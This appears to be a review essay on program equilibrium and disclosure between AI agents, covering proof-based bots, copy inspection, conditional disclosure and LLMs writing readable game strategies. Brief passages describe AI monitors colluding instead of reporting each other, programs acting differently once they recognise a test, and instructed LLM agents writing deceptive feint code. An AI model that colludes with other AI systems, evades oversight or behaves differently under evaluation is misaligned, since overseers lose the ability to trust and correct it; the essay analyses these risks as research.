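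Some gaps remain even when computing power is not a constraint. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. When it meets DUPOC, it searches for a proof that it is facing CUPOD, finds none and cooperates. To cooperate in return, DUPOC would have to prove, within the same length limit, that this search fails. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists, or therefore whether DUPOC cooperates. Of the 78 possible pairings among the twelve programs in their study, 9 depend on unsolved questions of this kind.

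The same problem affects PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed to improve on FairBot. FairBot cooperates even with programs that always cooperate, although it could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting against them. PrudentBot therefore also requires a proof that the other program defects against one that always defects. In the original theory, two PrudentBots cooperate. But Duclaux and colleagues find that if both checks have the same length limit, whether two PrudentBots cooperate depends on the unsolved question.

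Experts can also misread very short programs. Critch and colleagues describe one that defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, the other will defect". They set an easy exercise about its behaviour, and their answer was that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. But Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every opponent. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that the program will defect also proves the statement, which makes the program defect. Löb's theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs, and the full set of proofs runs to about 159,000 lines.

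Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when the programs can read each other's source code. If B submits a program that always defects, A can do no better than to defect as well. Access to source code makes cooperation possible, but the players may still both defect.

To see which equilibrium is more likely, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs meet at random and those with above-average payoffs become more common. With eight kinds of program and fully readable code, all 1,000 populations reached full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every one, usually alongside programs that would have been open to exploitation without it. The researchers then added one program that cooperates with everyone except DUPOC and another that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD, and 97.5 per cent of populations still reached full cooperation. These results are encouraging, but the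 starting populations were random mixtures, and a world in which nearly everyone already defects would be harder to change.

### Seeing only part of the program

Real rivals will rarely have each other's complete code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each program receives only one number measuring how similar the two programs are. Duclaux and colleagues instead take the same eight programs as before and give each one probabilities for which program it is facing.

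| Program | Rule | Against its own copy |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | Cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects | Defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the other program would do to CooperateBot | Cooperates |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the other would do to DefectBot | Defects |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the other would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | Defects |
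| EBot | Defects if the other would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the other would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it | Cooperates |
| DUPOC | Defects unless it proves that the other will cooperate | Cooperates |
| CUPOD | Cooperates unless it proves that the other will defect | Defects |

The researchers varied transparency and caution. Transparency is how much of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity the information removes, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Caution is how sure a program must be before it cooperates. Suppose DUPOC thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that its opponent is another DUPOC and a 15 per cent chance that it is DefectBot. DUPOC cooperates if its caution is 0.8 but defects if it is 0.9. It is no longer guaranteed against exploitation, because an opponent it cooperates with may be DefectBot.

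Duclaux and colleagues also modelled two ways a program could mistake one opponent for another. A program with information about behaviour is most likely to confuse opponents that act alike, while one with information about code is most likely to confuse opponents whose source code looks alike. They tested transparency in steps of 0.01, and the table gives the lowest level at which a fully cooperative equilibrium existed.

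| Caution | Behavioural information | Information about the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these levels, every simulated population reached full cooperation, and the change was abrupt. For example, with behavioural information and caution at 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every population cooperated fully at 0.48. More cautious programs needed more information, and programs that insisted on certainty cooperated only when they knew exactly which program they were facing. Full cooperation required less transparency with information about the code when caution was 0.7 or less, and with behavioural information when caution was 0.8 or 0.9.

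Below the critical level, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection. The exceptions occurred with behavioural information, at a transparency of 0.03 for caution 0.7, from 0.13 to 0.15 for caution 0.8, and from 0.34 to 0.37 for caution 0.9. At these levels the populations never settled because DUPOC, CUPOD, EBot and TitForTatBot kept displacing one another, and about a fifth of encounters ended in mutual cooperation.

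The single critical level also depends on Duclaux and colleagues' assumption that the short proofs do not exist, since the questions of proof length are unsolved. If the short proofs do exist, high transparency still favours cooperation, but more cautious programs also have cooperative equilibria at some low levels of transparency, which disappear as transparency rises and then return. The finding that high transparency favours cooperation is therefore more secure than the exact thresholds.

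Duclaux and colleagues see this cooperation as a problem. They consider AI systems that people assign to monitor each other. Each system would gain by reporting the other's misconduct, but both do better if neither reports. Cooperating therefore means colluding against the people in charge. Access to each other's source code, which lets rivals keep a deal, could also help two AI systems evade oversight.

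### Changes that a rival cannot see

Duclaux and colleagues also prove a theorem about when inspection achieves nothing. A player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program it submits and whatever it learns about its rival, it could switch to another program that looks the same to the rival but takes any action the player wants. If both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria, in which nobody picks a program at random, have exactly the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

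Suppose two programs cooperate in equilibrium. A could then replace its program with one that looks the same to B but defects. B's program would receive the same information as before and still cooperate, so A would get 3 instead of 2. Since A gains by switching, the original pair was not an equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a deal fails if only one side's program is open to useful inspection. Suppose the other side, A, has undetectable deviations. The argument above then implies that A defects in any pure equilibrium. B can always get at least 0 by submitting DefectBot, so it defects too rather than accept the −1 it would get by cooperating.

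The theorem does not rule out useful partial inspection. B needs information that would change if the behaviour of A's program changed, and may not need much of it. But even a large amount of information can be worthless. If B can read everything in A's program except the line that decides whether to cooperate, A can change that line without B noticing.

Testing a program from outside can leave the same gap. Even if A's program cooperates in all 1,000 of B's test cases, A could have written it to defect in every other case. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing can deter cheating only if the program cannot distinguish a test from a real encounter. They relate this to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to recognise a test. The American inspectors at Votkinsk dealt with a similar problem by choosing which missile canisters the plant had to open.

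### From toy programs to AI systems

The negative result carries over to real AI systems better than the positive ones do. The theorem about undetectable deviations covers any two-player game with a finite set of moves and programs, regardless of how the programs work internally. The critical levels come from one list of eight very short programs. Each program in the experiment has access to the whole list and receives accurate information about its opponent, whereas a company negotiating with an unfamiliar AI agent would have neither. The threshold of 0.48 therefore doesn't indicate how much two AI developers would need to disclose. Duclaux and colleagues call their programs toys and say that much work remains before the theory applies to large neural networks.

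Proof-based cooperation will be especially hard to transfer to neural policies, which have no short list of rules to reason about. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving what a large network will output may be difficult or impossible. Lin and colleagues add that feeding one network's weights into another would take an extremely large amount of computation, and that the weights would not have a clear meaning because different sets can produce the same behaviour. They have language models write policies as readable code instead.

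Randomness is a smaller obstacle. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with probability at least *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q* itself. When two such programs meet, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90 per cent if *q* is 95 per cent.

Simulation looks more promising for neural networks, because anyone who has the weights can run a network without understanding it. A useful simulation of an AI agent would also need the agent's instructions and memory, and a setting that the copy could not distinguish from a real one. A rival with all of this could check a promise the agent had made, but it could also run the copy thousands of times to find the worst offer the agent would accept. The transparency–security trade-off therefore applies to programs too.

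## The proposal that AI systems let rivals inspect copies of themselves

A rival that holds a copy of an AI agent can use it to test the agent's promises, but can also search the copy for weaknesses. In the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) described an arrangement for future artificial general intelligences that might keep the benefit and avoid most of the danger. Two agents copy themselves, and the copies inspect each other and send back only the facts the agents need to reach a deal. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay in the series, gives the details.

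### Copies and joint successors

AI agents are software, so they are easy to copy. Clifton and colleagues suggest that each agent could let its rival examine a copy until the rival was satisfied that it understood the agent's commitments. The rival could also learn from the copy how much the agent expects to lose by fighting. Governments have no comparable way to learn each other's intentions. In early 1989, the Bush administration could not question a copy of Gorbachev about what he would do if East Germany collapsed.

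Two agents might also bind themselves to a treaty by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry it out. This is called a value handshake. In the second worked example, B attacks because A will be strong enough in the second period to break its promise to pay 30. Suppose A and B build a successor in the first period, give it control of both armies and design it to make the payment. A can no longer break the promise, so B has no reason to attack. The successor has to control A's army because otherwise A could ignore it.

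Leskelä's essay, also published as *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, describes an older version of this idea, in which agents whose goals are explicit formulas merge those formulas into one, but a neural network contains no such formula. Leskelä also considers a more modest joint project, an arbitrator that only checks whether agents will keep their promises. If several agents of similar ability built it together, none could easily bias it in secret. But the arbitrator would need far more computing power than the agents it judged, and it might use more resources than their deals were worth.

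### Why capable agents might still fight

Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why conflict could persist. One is time pressure. An agent that stops to build a more transparent successor may fall behind a rival that doesn't. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, since both agents might prefer that both stopped. They could agree to slow down, but they would have to verify that agreement before they had built the tools to do so.

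AI systems might also become able to start a destructive war before they can examine each other's workings or design a successor. In that case, they would for a while be little better than governments at avoiding war.

These two problems might be temporary, but the third could be permanent. An agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many details that a rival could learn it only by running resource-intensive simulations of one situation after another. The rival might also be unable to tell whether the agent had disclosed its real private information. Leskelä thinks much depends on whether an agent needs fewer resources to hide its intentions than others need to detect that it is hiding them, and nobody yet knows the answer for advanced AI systems.

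Partial progress could make conflict worse. Clifton and colleagues point out that an agent whose threats have become more credible may make more of them, and will then sometimes carry them out. Their evidence is unpublished modelling, so outsiders cannot check it. Leskelä is more hopeful, because complex commitments are hard to verify without the other side's help, and the target of a threat has little reason to help its enemy prove that the threat is real. The exception is a simple automatic device, such as a system that launches missiles when its sensors detect an attack, because a rival can understand it without much study.

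### Which causes each remedy removes

The table sorts the causes of conflict by whether disclosure removes them alone, together with binding commitments, or not at all.

| Cause of conflict | Disclosure alone | Disclosure and binding commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Private information that is safe to show | Removes it | Removes it |
| Private information that also exposes a weakness | Often fails, because the owner stays silent | Can remove it |
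| Commitment problem | Does not remove it | Can remove it |
| Incompatible commitments made in advance | Does not remove it | Does not remove it, and may make it more likely |
| Preference for conflict | Does not remove it | Does not remove it |

Clifton and colleagues argue informally that their list includes every cause of war, apart from a few implausible cases, between agents that always choose what they expect to be best for them. The list leaves out wars that start because an agent malfunctions or makes a mistake.

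Incompatible commitments can cause a war even when the agents know each other's strength and can bind themselves perfectly. In the first worked example, suppose everyone knows that A is strong. A expects 70 from war and B expects 10, so both prefer any split that gives A between 70 and 90. But if A has already bound itself to accept nothing below 85, and B has bound itself to offer nothing above 75, they fight and destroy 20. Inspecting a copy of A would reveal A's commitment to B, but would not prevent the war if B had already made its own.

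Agents could prepare for clashing demands by committing to a fallback, such as a second round of bargaining, though their demands in that round could clash too. Another proposal, the surrogate goal, would limit the damage when an agent carries out a threat. Designers would make an AI system respond to threats of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it responds to threats against what its owner cares about. A rival could then gain just as much by threatening the harmless thing.

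A preference for conflict is harder to remove because there may be no deal that both sides want. Suppose A, still known to be strong, cares as much about B's losses as about its own gains. War would put A ahead of B by 70 − 10 = 60, so A will now accept nothing below an 80 to 20 split, which puts it ahead by the same amount. B would concede up to 90, so they can still reach a deal. But if B is equally spiteful, it will concede no more than 80, leaving 80 to 20 as the only split both will accept. Inspection still helps when only A is spiteful, because B learns from it that A will refuse 75.

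Clifton and colleagues think total spite is unlikely, but they warn that training could produce weaker forms of it. If developers keep the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can improve its position by harming the others, even if this also lowers its own score somewhat. Inspecting the finished agent would only reveal its preference for harming others, so developers would have to remove the part of the training that encouraged it.

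### Disclosing only to a counterpart that is bound

Copy inspection offers the most over ordinary arms control when private information exposes a weakness, because the trade-off between transparency and security has defeated many inspections between states. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) modelled a solution they call conditional disclosure, in which a player reveals private information only to a counterpart that is bound to use it in an agreed way. A revised version appeared in 2023 as *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*.

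The main example is a country that can prove its military strength only by admitting inspectors who will also find its weak point, which is in one of two places. A rival that doesn't know which place it is won't attack, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong one than it would gain by attacking the right one. After an inspection, the rival would know where to attack.

The same problem arises in the first worked example. If proving its strength exposes a weakness that cuts a strong A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.6, B can offer it 50 instead of 70. Fighting with the weakness still hidden is worth 70 to a strong A, so it stays silent, rejects B's offer of 40 and fights, and war still happens half the time.

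Now suppose B hands its decision to a program that A can read. The program is bound to offer 70 if A proves that it is strong, to offer 40 if A shows nothing, and never to use or pass on what it learns about A's weakness. A strong A can safely prove its strength to this program, and it accepts the 70. A weak A cannot pass for a strong one, so it accepts 40, and there is no war in either case.

| What A can do | What a strong A does | Strong A gets | Weak A gets | B's average | Chance of war |
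|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove nothing | Fights | 70 | 40 | 35 | one half |
| Prove its strength and keep its weakness hidden | Discloses and settles | 70 | 40 | 45 | none |
| Prove its strength only by exposing its weakness | Stays silent and fights | 70 | 40 | 35 | one half |
| Expose both, but only to a program bound to offer 70 | Discloses and settles | 70 | 40 | 45 | none |

B gets the whole benefit of being bound by the program. Without it, B could promise to offer 70, but after seeing that A was weak, B would do better to offer 50 and keep the other 50. A expects this, so it discloses nothing. When A is strong, it gets 70 either way, so in practice B would have to offer slightly more to give A a reason to disclose.

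DiGiovanni and Clifton also work out when the problem arises. Let *p*<sub>S</sub> and *p*<sub>W</sub> be the chances that a strong and a weak A win, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the costs of war as fractions of the prize. B makes the low offer, and so risks war, if it thinks the probability that A is strong is below

(*p*<sub>S</sub> − *p*<sub>W</sub>) / (*p*<sub>S</sub> − *p*<sub>W</sub> + *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>).

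In the example, the threshold is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If B thinks the probability that A is strong is above 0.6, it makes the safe offer of 70 without any inspection.

No binding program is necessary if A can prove its strength without revealing its weakness. If A is strong, it then has no reason to stay silent, so B can treat silence as a sign of weakness. Economists call this unravelling, because with many levels of strength the strongest disclose first, then the next strongest, and so on until only the weakest have anything to hide. In simple cases, some software could prove one fact while keeping others hidden. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose AI agents deal with one another, recommends ways for an agent to certify that it has enough money for a purchase without showing its bank balance.

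Separating strengths from weaknesses would be much harder inside a neural network. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that an agent may expose information others could exploit if it has to share all its weights, with no clean division into modules. Leskelä doubts that such a division would be reliable even in an agent built from modules, because the agent might use a trustworthy-looking module dishonestly.

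### The device and the theorem

In the general model, each player learns its own private information and then submits a device, which is a rule with two parts. One part determines which other players see that information, and the other determines the player's action. Both can depend on the devices the other players submit.

In the equilibrium that DiGiovanni and Clifton construct, every player submits an agreed device that discloses its owner's information only to others who submitted it too. If everyone did, they learn one another's information and carry out the deal. If one player submitted something else, the others punish that player and withhold their own information from it. Earlier devices of this type disclosed information to everyone, which left the punishing players open to exploitation.

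The theorem covers every outcome that meets two conditions:

- The players could bring it about together if they pooled all their information.
- Each player, whatever it privately knows, expects at least as much as it could secure if the others combined against it and told it nothing.

For any such outcome, some set of devices produces it in equilibrium. These outcomes include efficient ones, where no player could do better without another doing worse. Binding commitments alone could not achieve as much, because players would have to rely on each other's reports of their private information, and some efficient deals would give them a reason to lie.

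The peaceful deal in the example meets both conditions. A strong A gets 70 and a weak A gets 40, as much as each expects from war. B gets 45 on average, more than the 25 it would get if A always fought. But the old outcome, with war half the time, also meets both conditions, since it gives B 35. The theorem therefore shows that a peaceful equilibrium exists, but not that the players will reach it.

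It also requires strong assumptions. Players may keep quiet but cannot present false evidence. Everyone can read everyone else's device, and nobody can override their own. The players start with the same estimate of how likely each possibility is, and they share a source of random numbers in case the deal involves drawing lots. DiGiovanni and Clifton say the model is an ideal standard that neither human institutions nor current AI systems come close to meeting.

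### Writing the device as a program

A device that works only with exact copies of itself is as fragile as CliqueBot, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that judges other programs by what they do. It extends Oesterheld's simulation method, in which a program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. In their version, cooperating means disclosing private information and carrying out the deal.

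Private information makes the method harder to use. B's program cannot cooperate outright before it knows whether to offer 70 or 40, so it must first check whether A's program discloses. The number of simulations can also grow exponentially. To ensure they end, the programs read shared random numbers, which stop all the simulations at one level together. A program is never told which level it is on, because a program that knew it was in a simulation could cooperate there and cheat in the real game.

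A player can still gain a little by submitting a different program. If *u* is the largest payoff in the game, the gain is at most

*u* [1/(1 − ε)<sup>2</sup> − 1].

For a prize of 100, this limit is about 11 if ε is 0.05 and about 2 if ε is 0.01. The smaller value requires more computation. The simulations are certain to end once two levels in a row draw a number below ε, which takes 420 levels on average if ε is 0.05 and 10,100 if it is 0.01. A practical version would probably need shortcuts, such as saving results that recur. DiGiovanni and Clifton believe neural networks could replace the fixed parts of the program with learned strategies, but they leave this question open.

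A program's source code may also contain the private information that its owner wants to protect, and copies could help with this. In the 2023 version, each agent places a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but cannot act on anything outside. The copies report only what the devices decide to do and to disclose. If a copy tries to send out something that the other agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that this needs no mediator, since the agents and their copies make all the decisions. But both sides would still have to trust whoever built the box, and know that the copy inside it matched the agent outside.

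Developers might have to cooperate before their agents could, because agents trained separately by two companies may be unable to recognise each other's commitments, which could be spread across billions of weights. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) makes a similar objection and adds that revealing source code may be impractical. Smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, are a simpler way to bind an agent, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends them for enforceable promises. But even if a smart contract made B pay A 70, B would still know where A's weak point is.

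### When transparency does harm

Being able to predict a rival perfectly does not always help. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. The simulated player either cannot tell whether this has happened or cannot react to it.

The first example is about trust. Alice has $100,000 and could let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI is honest, it earns a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. If it cheats, Bobble takes all $150,000. Alice expects it to cheat, so she leaves her money in the bank. Bobble then shares some of the AI's source code, so Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI and find out what it will do.

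In the new equilibrium, Alice simulates the AI five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking, while Bobble cheats 7 per cent of the time. On average, Alice is $16,250 better off than if she had kept her money in the bank, and Bobble is $25,000 better off. If a simulation cost only $1,000, Alice would check just as often, but Bobble would cheat only 1 per cent of the time and Alice's gain would rise to $23,750. However, the game still has the equilibrium in which Alice never invests.

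Kovařík and colleagues generalize this result. They prove that if distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, and simulation takes few enough resources, the game with simulation has an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original game. The proof excludes some games with tied payoffs.

When distrust is not the only obstacle, simulation can hurt either player or both. If the players' interests are completely opposed, it can only help the one who simulates, but in other games it can hurt that player. In one such game, the rival does best to give way whatever the first player does, so the first player gets 2 and the rival gets 1. If the first player can simulate the rival, the rival may decide to hold out, knowing that the first player will see this and give in. The first player then gets 1 and the rival gets 2. A stubborn commitment is useful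 only if the other side can see it, so better inspection may encourage agents to make commitments that can clash.

Simulation leaves both players worse off in an example about a password. Two partners can start a business that earns each of them 100. One of them would keep her profits in an account protected by a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess would send the other partner to jail, so he wouldn't try to steal the money. But if he could simulate her, he would learn the password. She foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100. She is in the same position as a strong A with a weak point, and an inspection that showed her honesty but not her password would solve the problem.

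Disclosure can do harm even when the party holding the information controls the disclosure and wants only to help. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) considers a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who does not know which. The table gives both sides' payoffs for each choice the attacker can make.

| What the attacker does | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
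|---|---|---|
| Launches a major attack | Defender 0, attacker −2 | Defender −10, attacker 3 |
| Launches a minor attack | Defender 2, attacker 1 | Defender 2, attacker 2 |
| Stays away | Defender 3, attacker 2 | Defender 3, attacker 0 |

With no further information, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking. It chooses the minor attack, and the defender gets 2. The outcome changes if there is an AI adviser that knows the defender's strength, can prove it publicly and always tries to help the defender. If the defender is strong, the adviser proves it, because the attacker will then stay away and the defender will get 3. The attacker can therefore infer that the defender is weak whenever the adviser is silent, and it launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 half the time, an average of −3.5.

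This is unravelling again, but here it leads to a major attack half the time instead of a peaceful settlement. The attacker's average payoff rises by only 1, from 1.5 to 2.5, while the defender's falls by 5.5. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds that in a broad class of games, a party may also end up worse off because it can disclose hard evidence.

The defender would keep its 2 if the adviser could bind itself in advance never to reveal anything. Copy inspection could leave a weak AI agent with the defender's problem, because rivals who know it could let them inspect a copy may take a refusal as proof of weakness. The agent would be safer if its rivals were unsure whether it could prove anything.

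## Language models writing programs that rivals can read

Copy inspection is still a proposal, but researchers have tested a simpler kind of openness on existing AI systems. A large language model, a neural network trained to produce text, can write code, so it can play a game by submitting a short program for its rival to read, even though nobody can read the model's weights in the same way.

Reading a rival's program used to be very hard to automate. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played at random. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could do better, then had models write programs to play against each other.

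### Predicting what a program will do

The reading test used 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library of Python code, with an average length of 76 lines. Each model saw the code of one strategy and had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Running the programs gave the right answers.

A model might recognise a famous strategy such as tit for tat by its name, so Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner made two harder versions of the test. In the first, they removed the programmers' comments and masked the class names, which label a program's main building blocks. In the second, they replaced nearly every name in the code with a random string.

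| Model | Original code | Class names masked | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

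The best model, o4-mini, was wrong about one in eight masked programs and one in six scrambled programs. Mistral Small's scores show that time to reason mattered much more than names. Newer models would probably do better.

Scrambling names is a mild form of obfuscation because it leaves the program's logic intact. Someone who wanted to mislead a reader could make the logic itself hard to follow, but the test did not include programs like that, and the people who wrote the library were not trying to fool anyone. A rival who was trying to mislead would choose a program that models misread, so an average score of 88 per cent is less reassuring than it sounds.

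The models were significantly less accurate on the 85 programs that act partly at random. Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. A program that defects by chance in 5 per cent of rounds has a 60 per cent chance of playing ten rounds without defecting, so even a perfect reader would have to guess whether it would defect.

The test also doesn't distinguish between a program that cooperates with everyone and one that retaliates forever after a single defection. Both count as cooperative, but a rival deciding whether to cheat would want to know which one it was facing.

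### Ten rounds of rewriting

In the games, the language model Kimi-K2 played every agent, with instructions that gave each agent one of three aims. Payoff-maximising agents tried to get the highest score. Cooperative agents tried to score highly without deceiving or harming their rival. Deceptive agents could mislead their rival whenever it helped, including through how their code looked.

Each match lasted ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a plan in ordinary language and turned it into a Python program, which then played ten moves. From the second round on, the agent could study its rival's code from the previous round before writing its own. The program also received the rival's current code as an input and could read it during play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran ten matches for each pairing.

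The experiments used two games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. In the Coin Game, two players moved around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player got 1 point for any coin, but the rival lost 2 points if the coin was the rival's colour.

The rival's code influenced the programs' decisions most in the first round, and much less after that. In the first round an agent had no earlier code to study, so its program had to do the reading. In later rounds the model read the rival's previous program before writing its next one. Another model, acting as a judge, classed only 9.9 per cent of the programs from rounds two to ten as developed independently of the rival's previous program. The agents were therefore responding to each other, but mostly by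 adjusting to the previous round, as players of a repeated game do. Program equilibrium depends instead on programs that respond to the code they are currently facing.

Only the deceptive agents made much use of feints, meaning programs that the judge thought were designed mainly to mislead. The judge could also read each agent's private plan, which the rival never saw, so the count of feints measures attempts at deception, not successes. The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. All three types generally did best against cooperative agents, which the other two types exploited only moderately.

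In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent read its rival's code from the previous round and saw that the rival chose its moves by a fixed rule. It then wrote a program that predicted each move and picked the best reply. The transparency–security trade-off can therefore arise even in a simple game. The agent also planned to make its own program look simpler than it was, but the finished code left out most of the disguise.

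### Which agents would spread

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated how populations of these agents would evolve, using the same kind of model as Duclaux and colleagues. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising agents took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the result depended on the starting mixture.

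They suggest that cooperative agents did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma because strategies like tit for tat are effective and easy to write. A similar strategy for the Coin Game must also handle positions and movement. Over the rounds, the programs became simpler in the Prisoner's Dilemma and generally more complex in the Coin Game. The stable deceptive population may be less alarming than it sounds, because agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma tended to settle on variants of tit for tat.

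Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, which overstates the result. The simulation compared three sets of instructions for one model and did not test whether some other program could have done better.

In a separate experiment, the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar code without requiring an exact copy. Over ten matches, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they did so again 305 times out of 306. These programs are much less fragile than CliqueBot. But the same model wrote both programs in each match from the same instructions, which also suggested tit for tat as a fallback, so programs from two rival companies might cooperate less.

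Lin and colleagues developed a related method in December 2025 for policy-conditioned policies, in which an agent's rule for acting takes the rival's rule as an input. A language model repeatedly rewrites its program in response to the rival's code, using scores from play and tests of whether the program runs. They report success in several coordination games and in a foraging game where agents have to work together on a grid. Players in such games have little to gain from betrayal, so the results are evidence that models can adapt to code they read, but not that reading it makes a promise credible.

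### An earlier experiment with learning agents

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) reports mixed results on whether transparent learning agents settle on cooperation, although Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite it as showing that they do not. Hutter studied very simple agents, each described by four probabilities. One was the chance that the agent would predict its rival's move before choosing its own. The others were its chances of cooperating after predicting cooperation, after predicting defection, and without making a prediction. The agents played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, adjusting their probabilities after each game.

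Learners that treated the rival as fixed always ended up defecting, while those that anticipated how the rival would adjust usually ended up cooperating, and almost always did with the best settings. In one set of runs, their payoffs averaged about 29, compared with 30 for full cooperation.

The simple learners failed even when Hutter started them close to Oesterheld's simulation program, which copies the move it predicts. Against such a rival, an agent does slightly better by cooperating without checking, because it avoids accidentally provoking retaliation. But once the agents check less, each has less reason to cooperate, and cooperation began to break down after a few hundred adjustments.

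Transparency helped much less in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Learners that anticipated each other each tried to force the other to swerve. When two of the most successful type met, they scored about 20 on average, no better than a pair of simple learners in which one always swerved. With some settings both drove straight on, the worst outcome for both. This is Clifton's problem of incompatible commitments, arising here between agents that could predict each other's moves.

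### Rules in plain language

In Glass's 2026 experiment, the strategies were short documents in English. A language model read two of them and applied the first to decide whether that strategy's owner would share a sum of money equally or take it all. The experiment paired each of nine strategies with every strategy, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

A strategy called Mirror, which shares only with those that would share with it, came first with a score of 59.1. The strategy that always shares scored 48.1, and the one that always takes came last with 40.4. Glass used Claude Opus 4.6 to apply the strategies. Two other models matched 79 and 78 of its 81 decisions, so the ranking does not depend much on the choice of model.

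However, when Mirror meets itself, its rule fits equally well whether both copies share or both take. The model chose sharing. Glass attributes this choice to the model applying the rules, not to the strategy, so a rival who had read only the documents could not have been sure of the result. English is easier for people to read than code, but it leaves more for the model to decide.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives models much less information, only a percentage for how similar their rival is to them. In the ordinary one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, every model tested except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The similarity score could lead models to cooperate, but its effect varied drastically between models, and cooperation became very difficult with more than two players. Two AI agents may therefore react differently to the same disclosure.

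### Can an unreadable agent make a readable promise?

In the experiments with language models, a rival reads a short program or document, but not the model that wrote it. If the program plays tit for tat, the rival can predict its next ten moves, but not what the model will write in the following round. Cooperative and deceptive agents could submit the same program for different reasons. A rival could not have told them apart by inspecting the weights either, because all of Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents in these matches ran on the same model and differed only in their instructions.

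One reply is that a rival doesn't need to read the model if the agent delegates the decision to a program short enough to check. The rival then has to trust only the program, and the agent can keep its weights, plans and weaknesses secret. This avoids much of the trade-off between transparency and security. A government could delegate decisions in the same way.

In the second worked example, B would need only a program that holds the 30 and is certain to pay it, whatever A's weights contain. But such a program binds its owner only under four conditions.

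| What must hold | What happens otherwise | In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games |
|---|---|---|
| The program that acts is the one the rival read | The rival relies on a decoy | The researchers ran the submitted code |
| The owner cannot replace it before it acts | The promise lasts only while it suits the owner | The code stayed fixed for ten moves, then the model rewrote it |
| The owner cannot act around it | The program keeps the promise and the owner breaks it | The games offered no other way to act |
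| The program makes the decision itself | The decision returns to an unreadable model | The instructions barred programs from importing other software |

The first two conditions guard against the undetectable deviations in Duclaux and colleagues' theorem. Such deviations would make even a very readable program worthless as a promise.

The third condition is easy to meet in a game but hard in a conflict. If A still controls the stronger army, it can take back by force the 30 that its program pays B. Like the joint successor, the program would need to control the army too. Delegation is more promising for a purchase or a loan, where the program can hold everything at stake.

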